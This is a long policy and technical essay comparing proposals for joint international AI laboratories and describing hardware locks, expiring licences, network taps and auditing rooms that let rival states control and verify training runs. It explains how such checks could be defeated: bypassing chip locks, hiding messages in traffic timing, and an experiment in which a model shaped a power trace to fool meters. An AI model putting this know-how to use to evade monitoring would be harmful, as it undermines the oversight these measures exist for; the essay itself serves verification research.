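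Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think that restraint requires countries to give up too much. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something more useful, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicine, science and wealth it would bring. By contrast, a country that shares AI gives up almost nothing, but its government might share an inferior model and keep a better one to itself.

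One proposal would merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that the American and Chinese governments fund and supply with the world's largest stock of chips. As long as the laboratory stays ahead of everyone else, each government knows that it has access to the best AI. The laboratory would train one base model and then fine-tune it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the chips used to run the models roughly equally, because a government that could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran would not be an equal partner.

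This plan aims to reduce *A* − *B*, the gap in the RAND payoff table between coming first and coming second. If both countries obtain the same AI at the same time, the gap closes, which removes most of the reason to race. But the gap closes only for what the joint laboratory produces. Goldstein and Salib do not propose a ban on other laboratories, so either country could still race in secret, using whatever its researchers had learned from their colleagues in the joint laboratory. They regard that exchange of ideas as an advantage, which it is if both countries keep the bargain, but it would also give a defector a better starting point.

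The plan does not specify where the laboratory would be or who could start and stop its training runs. It implies that each government would run its own version of the model on its half of the inference chips. That would put the two countries on an equal footing, but neither would need the other's consent to use the model, so the plan would not bind either of them.

The equal split would also require a large transfer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites an October 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, which put computing power at 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China. An equal division would have given each country 655,000, so the United States would have had to hand over nearly two fifths of its stock or pay for China to catch up. If the partnership then broke down, China would keep any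 chips on its soil. Finland saw the same kind of risk in ceding its islands.

Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", partly because of the danger of espionage. He proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies, mainly to share costs. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a leading training run might need tens of millions of H100 equivalents, about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

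The American government would make the decisions, but allies would have a right to be heard and could withdraw. The arrangement would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, whose partners contribute money and parts and receive different levels of access in return. Belfield argues that allies would have some influence because Washington would have to keep most of them content. But an ally that left would take only its money, its researchers and perhaps its chip-making equipment, while the machines and the model weights would stay behind. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States afterwards denied them access to the bomb. Iran had a similar experience with its shares in Eurodif.

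Belfield also describes a way to divide control over a training run cryptographically, so that the chips start only when every party has approved the workload. This would be joint control in the strict sense, but Belfield proposes it for a separate agreement on chip exports, to make smuggled chips useless, and does not include it in the allied project.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as work in progress, goes further towards shared control among allies. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and invite other countries, including China, to join later. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them, with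 the rest set aside for other countries and investors. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

The United States would have enough votes to start a training run on its own, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches at the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights, give each founder a part and require two thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Both measures are meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once the project has created AGI. Like the keys in Norland, the kill switches would restrain the host only until its engineers disconnected them.

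Intelsat is the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better model for a shared AI project than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. A commercial purpose also makes the design less of a restraint, because investors in an AI company, even one that governments own, will want it to produce something.

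Abecassis and colleagues' *Blueprint*, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that excludes both superpowers. Its members would be what the paper calls bridge powers, countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough of either to compete alone. Without a model of their own, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners can cut off access, or use less AI and fall behind. The partners would share costs and licences and run a few core facilities, fewer than one per member. Member governments would oversee the partnership, while an appointed management would make most decisions quickly.

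The partnership is meant to reach the frontier and keep up with it, and the *Blueprint* has no rule letting one member veto another's use of the results. It would start far behind, since in the Epoch AI count the G7 countries other than the United States together had 79,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent of the American figure. Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up for this by improving algorithms and recruiting researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would still need American-designed chips, so the US government could make it hard to expand, though it could not shut it down.

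### Does a joint laboratory speed up what it should restrain?

Two countries that pooled their best researchers and chips would probably build powerful AI sooner than either could alone. Forethought's project would deliberately fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, a run three times larger is about ten months ahead of the trend, and one ten times larger is about 20 months ahead. MIRI objects more generally that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that an international body wouldn't either.

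Forethought admits that its project would bring AGI forward, but accepts this in exchange for more control over its development, "including the ability to stop and start". A laboratory with a large lead can pause at a dangerous moment without being caught by its competitors, and Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause could be extremely valuable once AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. The project's larger training runs would extend its lead by roughly as much as they bring AGI forward. If the project used its whole lead to pause, the most dangerous systems would arrive at about the same time as they would have without it, but researchers would have had the pause to study a model close to those systems in capability instead of a much weaker one.

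That argument assumes that the project's managers would use the lead to pause, even with investors and governments waiting for results, and that competitors would not respond by building larger clusters or stealing the weights. China is not among the founding members in Forethought's proposal, and it would see a rival's power jump by a year or two's worth of progress. In Powell's model, such a shift can lead to war. Belfield thinks that including allies would reassure Beijing somewhat, since the United States could hardly persuade a whole coalition to join a surprise attack without word getting out.

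Including China would reduce that danger. Goldstein and Salib argue that governments neglect safety because they fear falling behind, so a jointly owned laboratory could take more time. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the case for MAGIC, relies on a worldwide cap on computing power for everyone outside the consortium. The consortium could then do its research without racing competitors.

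The reply is convincing for a facility with a monopoly, which sets the pace for everyone, but much weaker for a laboratory that has to compete. The bridge powers' partnership would add a competitor, although Abecassis and colleagues hope that its example would encourage others to develop AI more responsibly. Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot model, absorb the remaining Western projects only in its fourth phase, and leave agreements with adversaries to the fifth. It would therefore speed up the race for several years before it could restrain other developers, and its members might lose interest in restraint once they were ahead.

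### Concentration of power

Whoever controls the world's only advanced AI laboratory may have more power than any past government. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with well-regulated private companies. Companies compete with one another and a government can restrain them by law, but no outside body could restrain a monopoly set up by the leading governments in the same way.

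The proponents mostly reply that the alternatives are worse. MIRI fears that, without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might end up in control of a superintelligence. Its draft agreement would prevent this by forbidding anyone to build one. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, and suggests narrow legal powers and multilateral checks to prevent this. A project that intends to build superintelligence cannot rely on a ban, and would have to control the power it created.

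Forethought argues that its project, unlike an American government programme, would give eight other founding states some influence over the result, and that each would insist on safeguards for fear of being left powerless. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first on five, including resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they assume that allies with no vote could restrain the American government by complaining or leaving. The kill switches and divided model weights in Forethought's plan would give allies a stronger means of restraint.

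*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which deals with a project under the American government, suggests limiting the supervisory board to technical safety. The board could not then decide how to use AI strategically, which would keep it from becoming too powerful. Somebody else would still have to make those decisions, and the paper does not try to solve the wider problem of concentrated power.

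Bringing in China would protect the two largest powers from each other and do less for everyone else. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, two governments would share the world's best AI and most of the chips to run it, and the plan gives no other country a say. Abecassis and colleagues want to escape this division of the world. MAGIC would offer every country membership and a share of the benefits. But for security reasons, Hausenloy and colleagues would let only some members take part in the most advanced research, and those members would know far more than the others about what the consortium was building.

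### The designs compared

The table lists the answers to the four questions for each design. Only the trusted cluster clearly requires two states to consent before a workload starts, and it would not be used for training.

| Design and purpose | Owner | Place | Who starts a workload | Who stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft agreement:** halt progress | Present owners | Monitored sites in each country | The owner, with the coalition's permission for medium-sized training runs | The owner or its government; other states only by pressure or force |
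| **Trusted cluster:** check models | Open | Open, if both states can inspect it | Both states, by approving the code | Open |
| **MAGIC:** hold progress back | The consortium | A neutral country such as Singapore | The consortium | The consortium |
| **CERN-style reply to *AI 2040*:** slow progress | The United States and China, perhaps with others | One shared site, not chosen | Not specified | Not specified |
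| **Joint US-China laboratory:** lead, and share the results | Both countries | Not specified | Not specified for training; apparently each country alone for inference | Not specified |
| **Belfield's allied partnership:** lead, and share the costs | Governments and companies | The United States | The American government, after consulting allies | The American government; allies can only leave |
| **Forethought's Intelsat-style project:** lead, and be able to pause | Shareholders, with 52 per cent American | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | The United States can do so with its own votes | Leaders of every founding country, by kill switch |
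| **Bridge powers' partnership:** reach the frontier | Member states | A few core facilities in member countries | Appointed managers, under the members' oversight | Not specified |

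## Multi-key access: who can start and stop a workload

The trusted cluster's rule is that nothing runs without both states' approval. Engineers have worked out in some detail how this rule could apply to frontier training. Each state would hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would work only while they had current permission from both states.

### One training run, from application to storage

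Suppose Norland wants to train a model for six weeks on the 100,000 chips it shares with Sudmark. Its application includes the code, a description of the data, the number of chips, a limit on the total computation and a list of the devices that may store the result. Sudmark's engineers review it and may ask for changes, such as a lower computation limit or a safety test halfway through. Once both sides are satisfied, each computes a fingerprint of the files and enters it in a shared log. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed even a comma in the files.

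Each government then signs the application with its own key. Hardware beside the chips checks for both signatures, so Norland cannot start the run by giving orders to the facility's managers. The permission lasts a short time, say a day, and the chips stop if either government fails to renew it. A training run saves its progress regularly, so it can resume from the last saved copy. These copies and the finished weights are encrypted before they leave the chips. Decrypting them takes both keys, so if the partners fall out on the thirtieth day, neither can take the half-trained model home and finish it alone.

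This example combines mechanisms from several designs. The signatures prove that both governments approved a particular program, but other checks must confirm that the chips are running it.

### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed plan for such a lock is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA. A small extra chip, the guarantee processor, monitors the AI chip and can block it. A sealed case around both, the secure enclosure, protects them from tampering.

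In the second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip. The processor could then work without relying on the chip's inner workings, which manufacturers keep secret, and could be simple enough for every party to inspect. One promising place is the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster, because an outside company could probably make a replacement card.

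The cryptography is mostly standard. Each state holds a private key, and the hardware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but not forge one. To stop anyone from reusing an old permission, the hardware can generate a random number each time and accept only a permission issued for that number. Petrie and Aarne also describe "encrypted cluster formation", which controls which chips can work together. The operator declares which chips will send data to which, and each guarantee processor asks an outside authority (here, the two states) to approve the list, possibly with limits on time or bandwidth. The processor then encrypts its chip's outgoing data with a temporary key and sends that key only to the approved chips. Any other chip would receive unreadable data and could not join the run.

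A secure enclosure might contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one immediately and permanently disables the chip. Joint control needs the tamper-responsive kind, because an inspector's report will not stop a government that has already openly broken the agreement.

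Sealing the chips in a case is awkward because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and many need repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A larger case could include spare chips so that nobody had to open it, but an intruder who broke in would reach more chips at once.

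Rival blocs are unlikely to trust each other's locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests fitting each device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The blocs could also nest one's enclosure inside the other's. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one in a thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device from a doctored batch of 1,000.

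Aarne and Petrie point out that a shared international project would not need FlexHEG, which they designed for states that want to prove something about their computing without revealing the details. Partners in one building can inspect the work directly. The hardware would be useful to these partners mainly because the lock would stay in place if one partner expelled the other's staff.

### What a key can block

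Engineers could place a lock at five points in a facility, and each would leave a defector with something.

| Gate | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Every workload on that supply | The host can connect another supply |
| Chip start-up | Chips without permission, or programs without signatures | Misuse of an approved program |
| Links between chips | Large runs that need chips outside the approved group | Inference and small training runs within the group |
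| Stored data | Opening weights and saved progress without both keys | Training a new model from scratch |
| Outgoing network | Rapid copying of weights to another site | Any use of the model inside the building |

A power switch is the simplest gate but the crudest, because it would shut down Sudmark's weather forecasts along with Norland's training run. A lock at start-up can be more selective. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for protecting AI models, allows only signed code to run on the chips that handle a protected model, and keeps the data encrypted everywhere else. The standard addresses theft and tampering, but a joint facility could use the same kind of gate and require two governments to sign the code.

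Slowing the connections between groups of chips can restrict training while leaving inference free, because training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model's answers are short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to the outside. The group could answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. The report warns that better methods of distributed training over slow connections would weaken this limit.

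Encryption uses some of a chip's computing power, and how much depends on where it happens. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting its fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory about 11 per cent. A gate at the edge of the machine therefore uses little computing power, but it reveals less about what the chip is doing.

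### How long permission should last

If Sudmark had to send the chips an "off" signal to stop a run, Norland could block it by cutting the cable. If the chips instead needed permission that expires, the run would stop when the permission ran out, even with the cable cut. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a lock inside the AI chip that works like a dead man's switch. The chip has an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each operation uses some of it, and the chip stops working when it runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a pause button, because governments could halt large AI projects after the chips have left the factory.

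The length of a licence determines how much computing a defector can do after the last renewal. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's limits, 100,000 H100s need about 12 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gives three months as an example of the renewal period, which would be long enough for nearly eight such runs. A one-day licence would allow less than a tenth of a run.

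If licences are very short, a broken connection could halt the whole facility, so Petrie suggests a period of days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Interruptions like those in the Llama 3 run would also be a problem, because a chip that had lost power would need a new licence before it could rejoin. Officials could not realistically meet every three hours to approve restarts, so the governments would have to authorise automatic renewals within the terms of a run they had already approved. A lock that counts operations also lets an owner leave chips idle and save the unused permission for later. Petrie and Aarne prefer a secure clock or, failing that, regular reports of use.

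### Starting and stopping as separate powers

Requiring both keys to start a run lets either partner veto it. Sudmark can block Norland's project by leaving the application unsigned, without having to prove that the project is dangerous. The pace of work then depends on whichever partner is more cautious or has more to gain from delay.

If the chips run by default, however, a unanimity rule lets any state block a new restriction. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, states sign new rules for the chips rather than individual runs, and a majority can keep the old rules in force if they cannot agree on new ones. The state most willing to take risks therefore sets the standard.

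Expiring permission lets either partner stop a run alone, and a partner could use this power to coerce the other. On the fortieth day of Norland's six-week run, Sudmark could refuse to renew permission unless Norland lifted a tariff. Because progress is saved, Norland would lose time rather than the whole run, but restarting would again take both keys, so the stoppage could last indefinitely. The threat would be worse if it applied to inference that hospitals and banks relied on every day.

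Aarne and Petrie propose to remedy this kind of hostage-taking by letting a majority extend a permission that is about to expire. That does not work with two partners, because a majority requires both. If one signature were enough, Norland could keep a run going against Sudmark's wishes.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, reasoning that AI development affects everyone and should have the consent of all the major parties. They do not expect states to use it often. A state falling behind could threaten a veto to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. To protect everyday services, they suggest applying the veto only to research and development chips. Chips that run finished models would fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that allow ordinary use but not research. A joint facility designed for restraint has good reason to divide its chips the same way,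 although they expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

A veto over renewal is most dangerous when held by a state that has secretly found a way around the lock. That state could unlock its own chips, refuse to renew everyone else's and pull ahead while its rivals' chips were locked. Aarne and Petrie model this choice simply, with keeping the agreement worth 1 to each side, winning the race worth *W* and losing it worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability *D*; otherwise, the first to defect wins with probability *p*. Defecting then has a higher expected value than keeping the agreement when *W*(1 − *D*)*p* > 1. If *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, *p* must be above 74 per cent for defection to be the better choice.

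They argue that an agreement based on verification alone would keep *p* close to one half, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected the breach. A lock that still bound the honest side would raise *p*, so binding could make an agreement less stable than verification. The argument reverses if a breach of even a few hours could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in 2025. The argument applies more strongly to a worldwide system of locks than to a single shared building. If Norland defeated the lock on the coast, Sudmark could still use any chips it had at home, unless those also needed Norland's signature.

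### What engineers have built

Parts of the system exist, but no public source describes a finished lock that can withstand an attack by a state. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that existing chips such as the H100 could support licensing within about a year by changing their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Nvidia already offers trusted execution environments like those proposed for the testing cluster.

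In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported work on a FlexHEG prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They meant it as a starting point for research, not a secure product. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) described tests of physically destroying a processor in response to tampering. Some arrangements worked and others failed.

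Progress on the complete system has been slower. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those most necessary for treaties are the least mature. These mechanisms include on-chip counters that measure computation and locks that enforce a limit. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed a tamper-resistant module for AI chips as a suggested project.

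A new joint facility could avoid much of the second delay by buying only chips with locks, without waiting for other data centres to replace theirs. Petrie and Aarne thought a lock added to existing chips might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to fit. Until then, the partners could treat the whole building as the secure enclosure and rely on guards, seals and cameras, which work only while both sides have access.

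### Holding a key and holding the machine

Keys bind a partner only as long as it doesn't tamper with the hardware. If Norland seized the building, how long its engineers took to bypass the locks would depend on where the locks were.

The engineers could replace power switches, network equipment and control servers with ordinary data-centre equipment, so locks in those places would gain Sudmark little time. A guarantee processor inside a sealed case would be harder to replace, especially if the designers had paired it with its AI chip so that neither worked alone. A lock built into the AI chip would be harder still. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small locks across each chip, each controlling an essential function, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of these locks would take up only about half a per cent of an H100.

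Petrie's main concern, however, is a secret non-state project with a budget of around a billion dollars. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious case, and a host that has seized a joint facility falls into this category. The host may also have helped design the locks and could have left a weakness in them.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long such a host would need. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. For one backup version of the lock, Petrie estimates that forging a licence by guesswork would take about a year after five years of normal use. That estimate is of little help in judging how long an attacker would need to alter the chip instead.

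The speed of the attack matters more than whether it is possible. A flaw in the locks' software could unlock every chip at once, whereas a physical method has to unlock them one at a time. The table shows how long Norland would need to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run on the 100,000 chips, at the same speed as before, if each chip joined the run as soon as it was unlocked.

| Chips freed per day | Days to complete the run |
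|---|---|
| All at once | 12 |
| 10,000 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 48 |
| 100 | 153 |

If engineers worked on 1,000 chips a day but half the chips self-destructed in the process, the run would take 68 days instead of 48. Norland could shorten these times by practising beforehand on similar chips bought elsewhere.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, rather than impossible. This is a more realistic goal for engineers, but it relies on other governments to respond. If a software flaw let someone bypass the locks, those governments would have less than two weeks to act.

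## Rival staff on site and checks on what the machines run

No existing lock can keep out a determined state, so for now the partners will have to guard the machines themselves. If both keep staff in the building day and night, each can see whether the other opens a case, moves a cable or carries in a device. The staff cannot see what a chip is computing, so engineers have also designed ways to check this from the data entering and leaving the machines.

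### Why visits are not enough

Permanent staff can watch the work as it happens, starting with construction, when it is easiest to hide a cable or a transmitter in a wall. An inspector who visits twice a year sees the building as its owner has prepared it, and has only seals and records to show whether the owner changed components between visits.

Repairs are the main reason for rival staff to be on site all the time. If a training run on 100,000 chips broke down as often per chip as Meta's Llama 3 run did on 16,000, it would stop about every 27 minutes. Some of those stoppages would need a technician at the rack, and each repair is a chance to fit an altered part. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) points out that short-term contractors constantly swap servers in ordinary data centres. A technician with regular access could get past keycards, cameras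 and access logs, then plant a listening device or fit a component that sends data elsewhere.

A joint facility would therefore need a version of the two-person rule that armed forces apply to nuclear weapons, with one person from each state present whenever anyone works on a machine. Spare parts could be kept in a store with two locks, and the pair could pick each part at random so that neither state could send a tampered part to a particular rack. When a disk failed, both would watch it being destroyed, since it might hold part of a model. The work could be divided as follows.

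| Area | Each side does alone | Both sides do together |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Prepares its own workloads | Install chips, open racks, change cables |
| Spare parts | Takes samples apart in its own laboratory | Store, choose and fit parts; destroy failed disks |
| Doors | Vets and pays its own staff | Admit people and search what they carry |
| Checking equipment | Builds and programs its own computers | Install the computers and guard the room |
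| Records | Keeps its own copies and picks samples to check | Release results and investigate mismatches |

A pair fails if one member bribes or threatens the other. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Norland could also expel Sudmark's staff. They could no longer monitor the site, but Sudmark would know at once that something was wrong.

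### Six ways to detect a breach

Staff are only one source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations without the others. The last column of the table covers how a shared building would affect each layer.

| Layer | Main weakness | Effect of a shared building |
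|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | States may distrust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips | The partners can agree on the chips before buying them |
| Taps on the network between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Both can watch the installation |
| Sensors such as power meters, with re-running of samples | Probably needs separate trusted computers | Both can guard the sensors and computers |
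| Whistleblowers | Depends on how many people are in on the violation, and how loyal they are | Many of the staff answer to the other state |
| Interviews with staff | Accomplices may lie successfully | Colleagues from the other state know what to ask |
| National intelligence agencies | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Little |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues treat finding data centres that a state has hidden elsewhere as a separate task, and sharing a facility doesn't help with it.

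One experiment shows how easily a cheat might fool inspectors who rely on a power meter. The tester asked an AI model, Fable, to write a training program whose electricity use, plotted over time, would trace the outline of a reclining man. Fable varied the size of the blocks in which the chip multiplied numbers, which moved the chip's power draw between about 100 and 250 watts. The outline was imperfect but recognisable, and the program was training a small model throughout. An operator who can shape a power trace into a picture can probably make it imitate the trace of an innocent workload.

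### From the cable to the sealed room

Network taps give more detailed evidence. Suppose Norland has permission to run a translation model on some of the shared chips. Sudmark wants to know that Norland is running nothing else, but Norland does not want Sudmark to read its customers' documents or copy the model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a system for this situation. The system includes a network device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues had specified two months earlier in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

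The partners first divide the chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred, and make sure that each group can reach the outside only through tapped cables. Each tap copies the passing data to a small device, which computes fingerprints of the data and sends only those to Sudmark. Norland keeps the data itself, along with a log of what each stretch of data contained, such as a customer's request or the model's answer. Norland also receives a copy of everything the device sends, and can confirm that Sudmark is getting nothing else by computing the same fingerprints from its own records.

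A second mechanism, called an active warden, removes hidden messages from network traffic. A sender can encode a message in the traffic's incidental numbers, such as connection identifiers, or in the time gaps between packets of data. The warden replaces the numbers with random ones and evens out the timing. If either state alone chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two.

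Some time later, Sudmark picks fingerprints at random and asks for the data behind them. Norland delivers the data to a sealed auditing room inside the facility, with no connection to any outside network except a few closely watched links. The room contains at least three small clusters: one that Norland trusts, one that Sudmark trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster does the following:

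1. It checks that the data match the fingerprints, so Norland cannot substitute an innocent record.
2. It runs the same model on the same request and compares the result with the answer that left the building.
3. It checks whether the rules allow the job, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
4. It compares its verdict with those of the other two.

A result leaves the room only if the verdicts agree. By default, it confirms only that the sample was in order, without revealing the content.

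Norland fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data or if they do not match the fingerprint. A different answer on the re-run is harder to interpret, because Norland may have lied in its log or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip. Sudmark could also cause errors deliberately to send information out of the room, since a missing result can carry one bit. Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate them. Technicians from both states who are already on site could start investigating within minutes.

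Sudmark needs to check only a small sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of them is false and it samples *n*, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 samples, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching a state that falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the cluster is. If each record represents the same amount of computing, one record in a thousand at a 100,000-chip facility covers the work of 100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about 33 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

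Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so it loses if Sudmark catches it even once. The odds are therefore against cheating, but a state that no longer cares about getting caught can ignore the fingerprints.

Taps on the outside cables have another limit. As Cankaya and colleagues explain, the taps only stop the results of a secret workload from leaving and do not directly prevent the workload itself. This matters particularly in a shared building, because Norland could train a forbidden model, leave it on the machines and seize the building when the model was ready. To prevent this, the partners would also need taps on the much faster links between the chips, or some way of checking what the machines hold in memory.

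### Why the two sides need not trust the same chip

Rival states would find it very hard to agree that a chip can be trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon. This adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. According to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

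Each chip in Cankaya's system needs to be trusted by only one side. Norland can assume that Sudmark's computers are full of spying equipment, because it sees everything they try to send and can block it. Sudmark doesn't have to trust the results from Norland's computers, because it checks independently with its own. The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. For example, one type of fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

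Sudmark might not be able to make an AI chip fast enough for the re-runs, and might have to use a commercial one it does not trust. In that case, Sudmark's own very simple computer would send the commercial chip Norland's inputs but not Norland's answer, then compare the two answers itself. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match without access to Norland's answer.

These checks fail if someone can run an extra cable or hide a radio transmitter. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Such monitoring is difficult in a national data centre because the owner controls the doors and a rival's guards are there as guests. The guards would also have to search a building that the owner had already wired.

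Both states can inspect the walls of a shared building before the machines arrive, and both control the doors afterwards. Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and where the checking state should receive the fingerprints. Joint construction would make the installation easier to secure, and Sudmark could receive the fingerprints in a guarded room down the corridor. The partners would still need a safe way to power the taps.

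However, a shared building makes it harder to keep the checking state from learning secrets. The auditing room is especially sensitive because it holds weights and customer data beside programmable devices that Sudmark controls, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya proposes keeping the room small, possibly just three racks, and guarding it with extreme caution.

### Could the checks tell training from inference?

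The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the recommendation set out in the *AI 2040* scenario, relies on similar checks. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029 and delays superintelligence until 2040. Data centres would keep serving users, but the American and Chinese governments would have to know that nobody was using them for secret training. The project estimates that unmonitored chips might make up as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's total, the optimistic end of its range.

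A technical assessment of the plan, by a self-described non-expert, based its target on that figure. If the checks slowed training on monitored chips a thousandfold, the hidden chips would become the larger worry. The assessment reviewed the plan's methods and listed open questions, and a contributor to the plan answered several of them.

The first method is to restrict the cables. Racks in a data centre are connected by a fast internal network and a slower one that leads outside, and the plan would remove the fast one. By the assessment's rough figures from ChatGPT, this alone would achieve little, because the outside network still carries about a quarter as much data. The assessment also suggested capping each rack at 10 megabytes a second, which should be enough to answer users. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) would then take more than a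 day to send.

Developers already have ways around such a cap. The team that trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. With the same technique, training a trillion-parameter model under the cap would be about ten times slower, rather than a thousand times. But Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of machines and a leading run would need thousands, so it is unclear how well the technique scales.

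It is also unclear how a cap could allow AI video, which needs a lot of outgoing data. The contributor replied that incoming video is a problem too. A small hidden cluster could train a model on practice material generated by the monitored racks, and keep sending the racks new weights through the allowance for incoming video.

The second method is to wipe the racks' memory regularly, so that no half-trained model can build up there. The contributor described wiping as a second line of defence, in case some data escaped the checks that are meant to cover every byte leaving a rack. Wiping also matters in a shared facility because a state that seizes the racks gets whatever is in them.

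Re-running samples raised a different question, which was how auditors could tell whether a program they do not recognise is training a model. The contributor answered that they should not have to, because the parties would approve a list of inference programs and model weights in advance. Partners who already sign each other's workloads would have such a list.

The most encouraging estimate is that training takes far more data and computation than answering a request. Anyone with the original model can reproduce its answer to a request of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from about two megabytes of input and a small amount of computation. Training on a trillion tokens, much less than leading developers use, takes about a million times more of both. Someone hiding a training run could divide it into steps no bigger than an ordinary request, but each step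 would need the half-trained model from the step before. For a large model, that is 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the input for the million-token request.

The partners could therefore set a limit far above what any user needs but far below what training requires. The estimate comes from one of the researchers who proposed such limits. The assessment called the idea promising but did not establish that it works.

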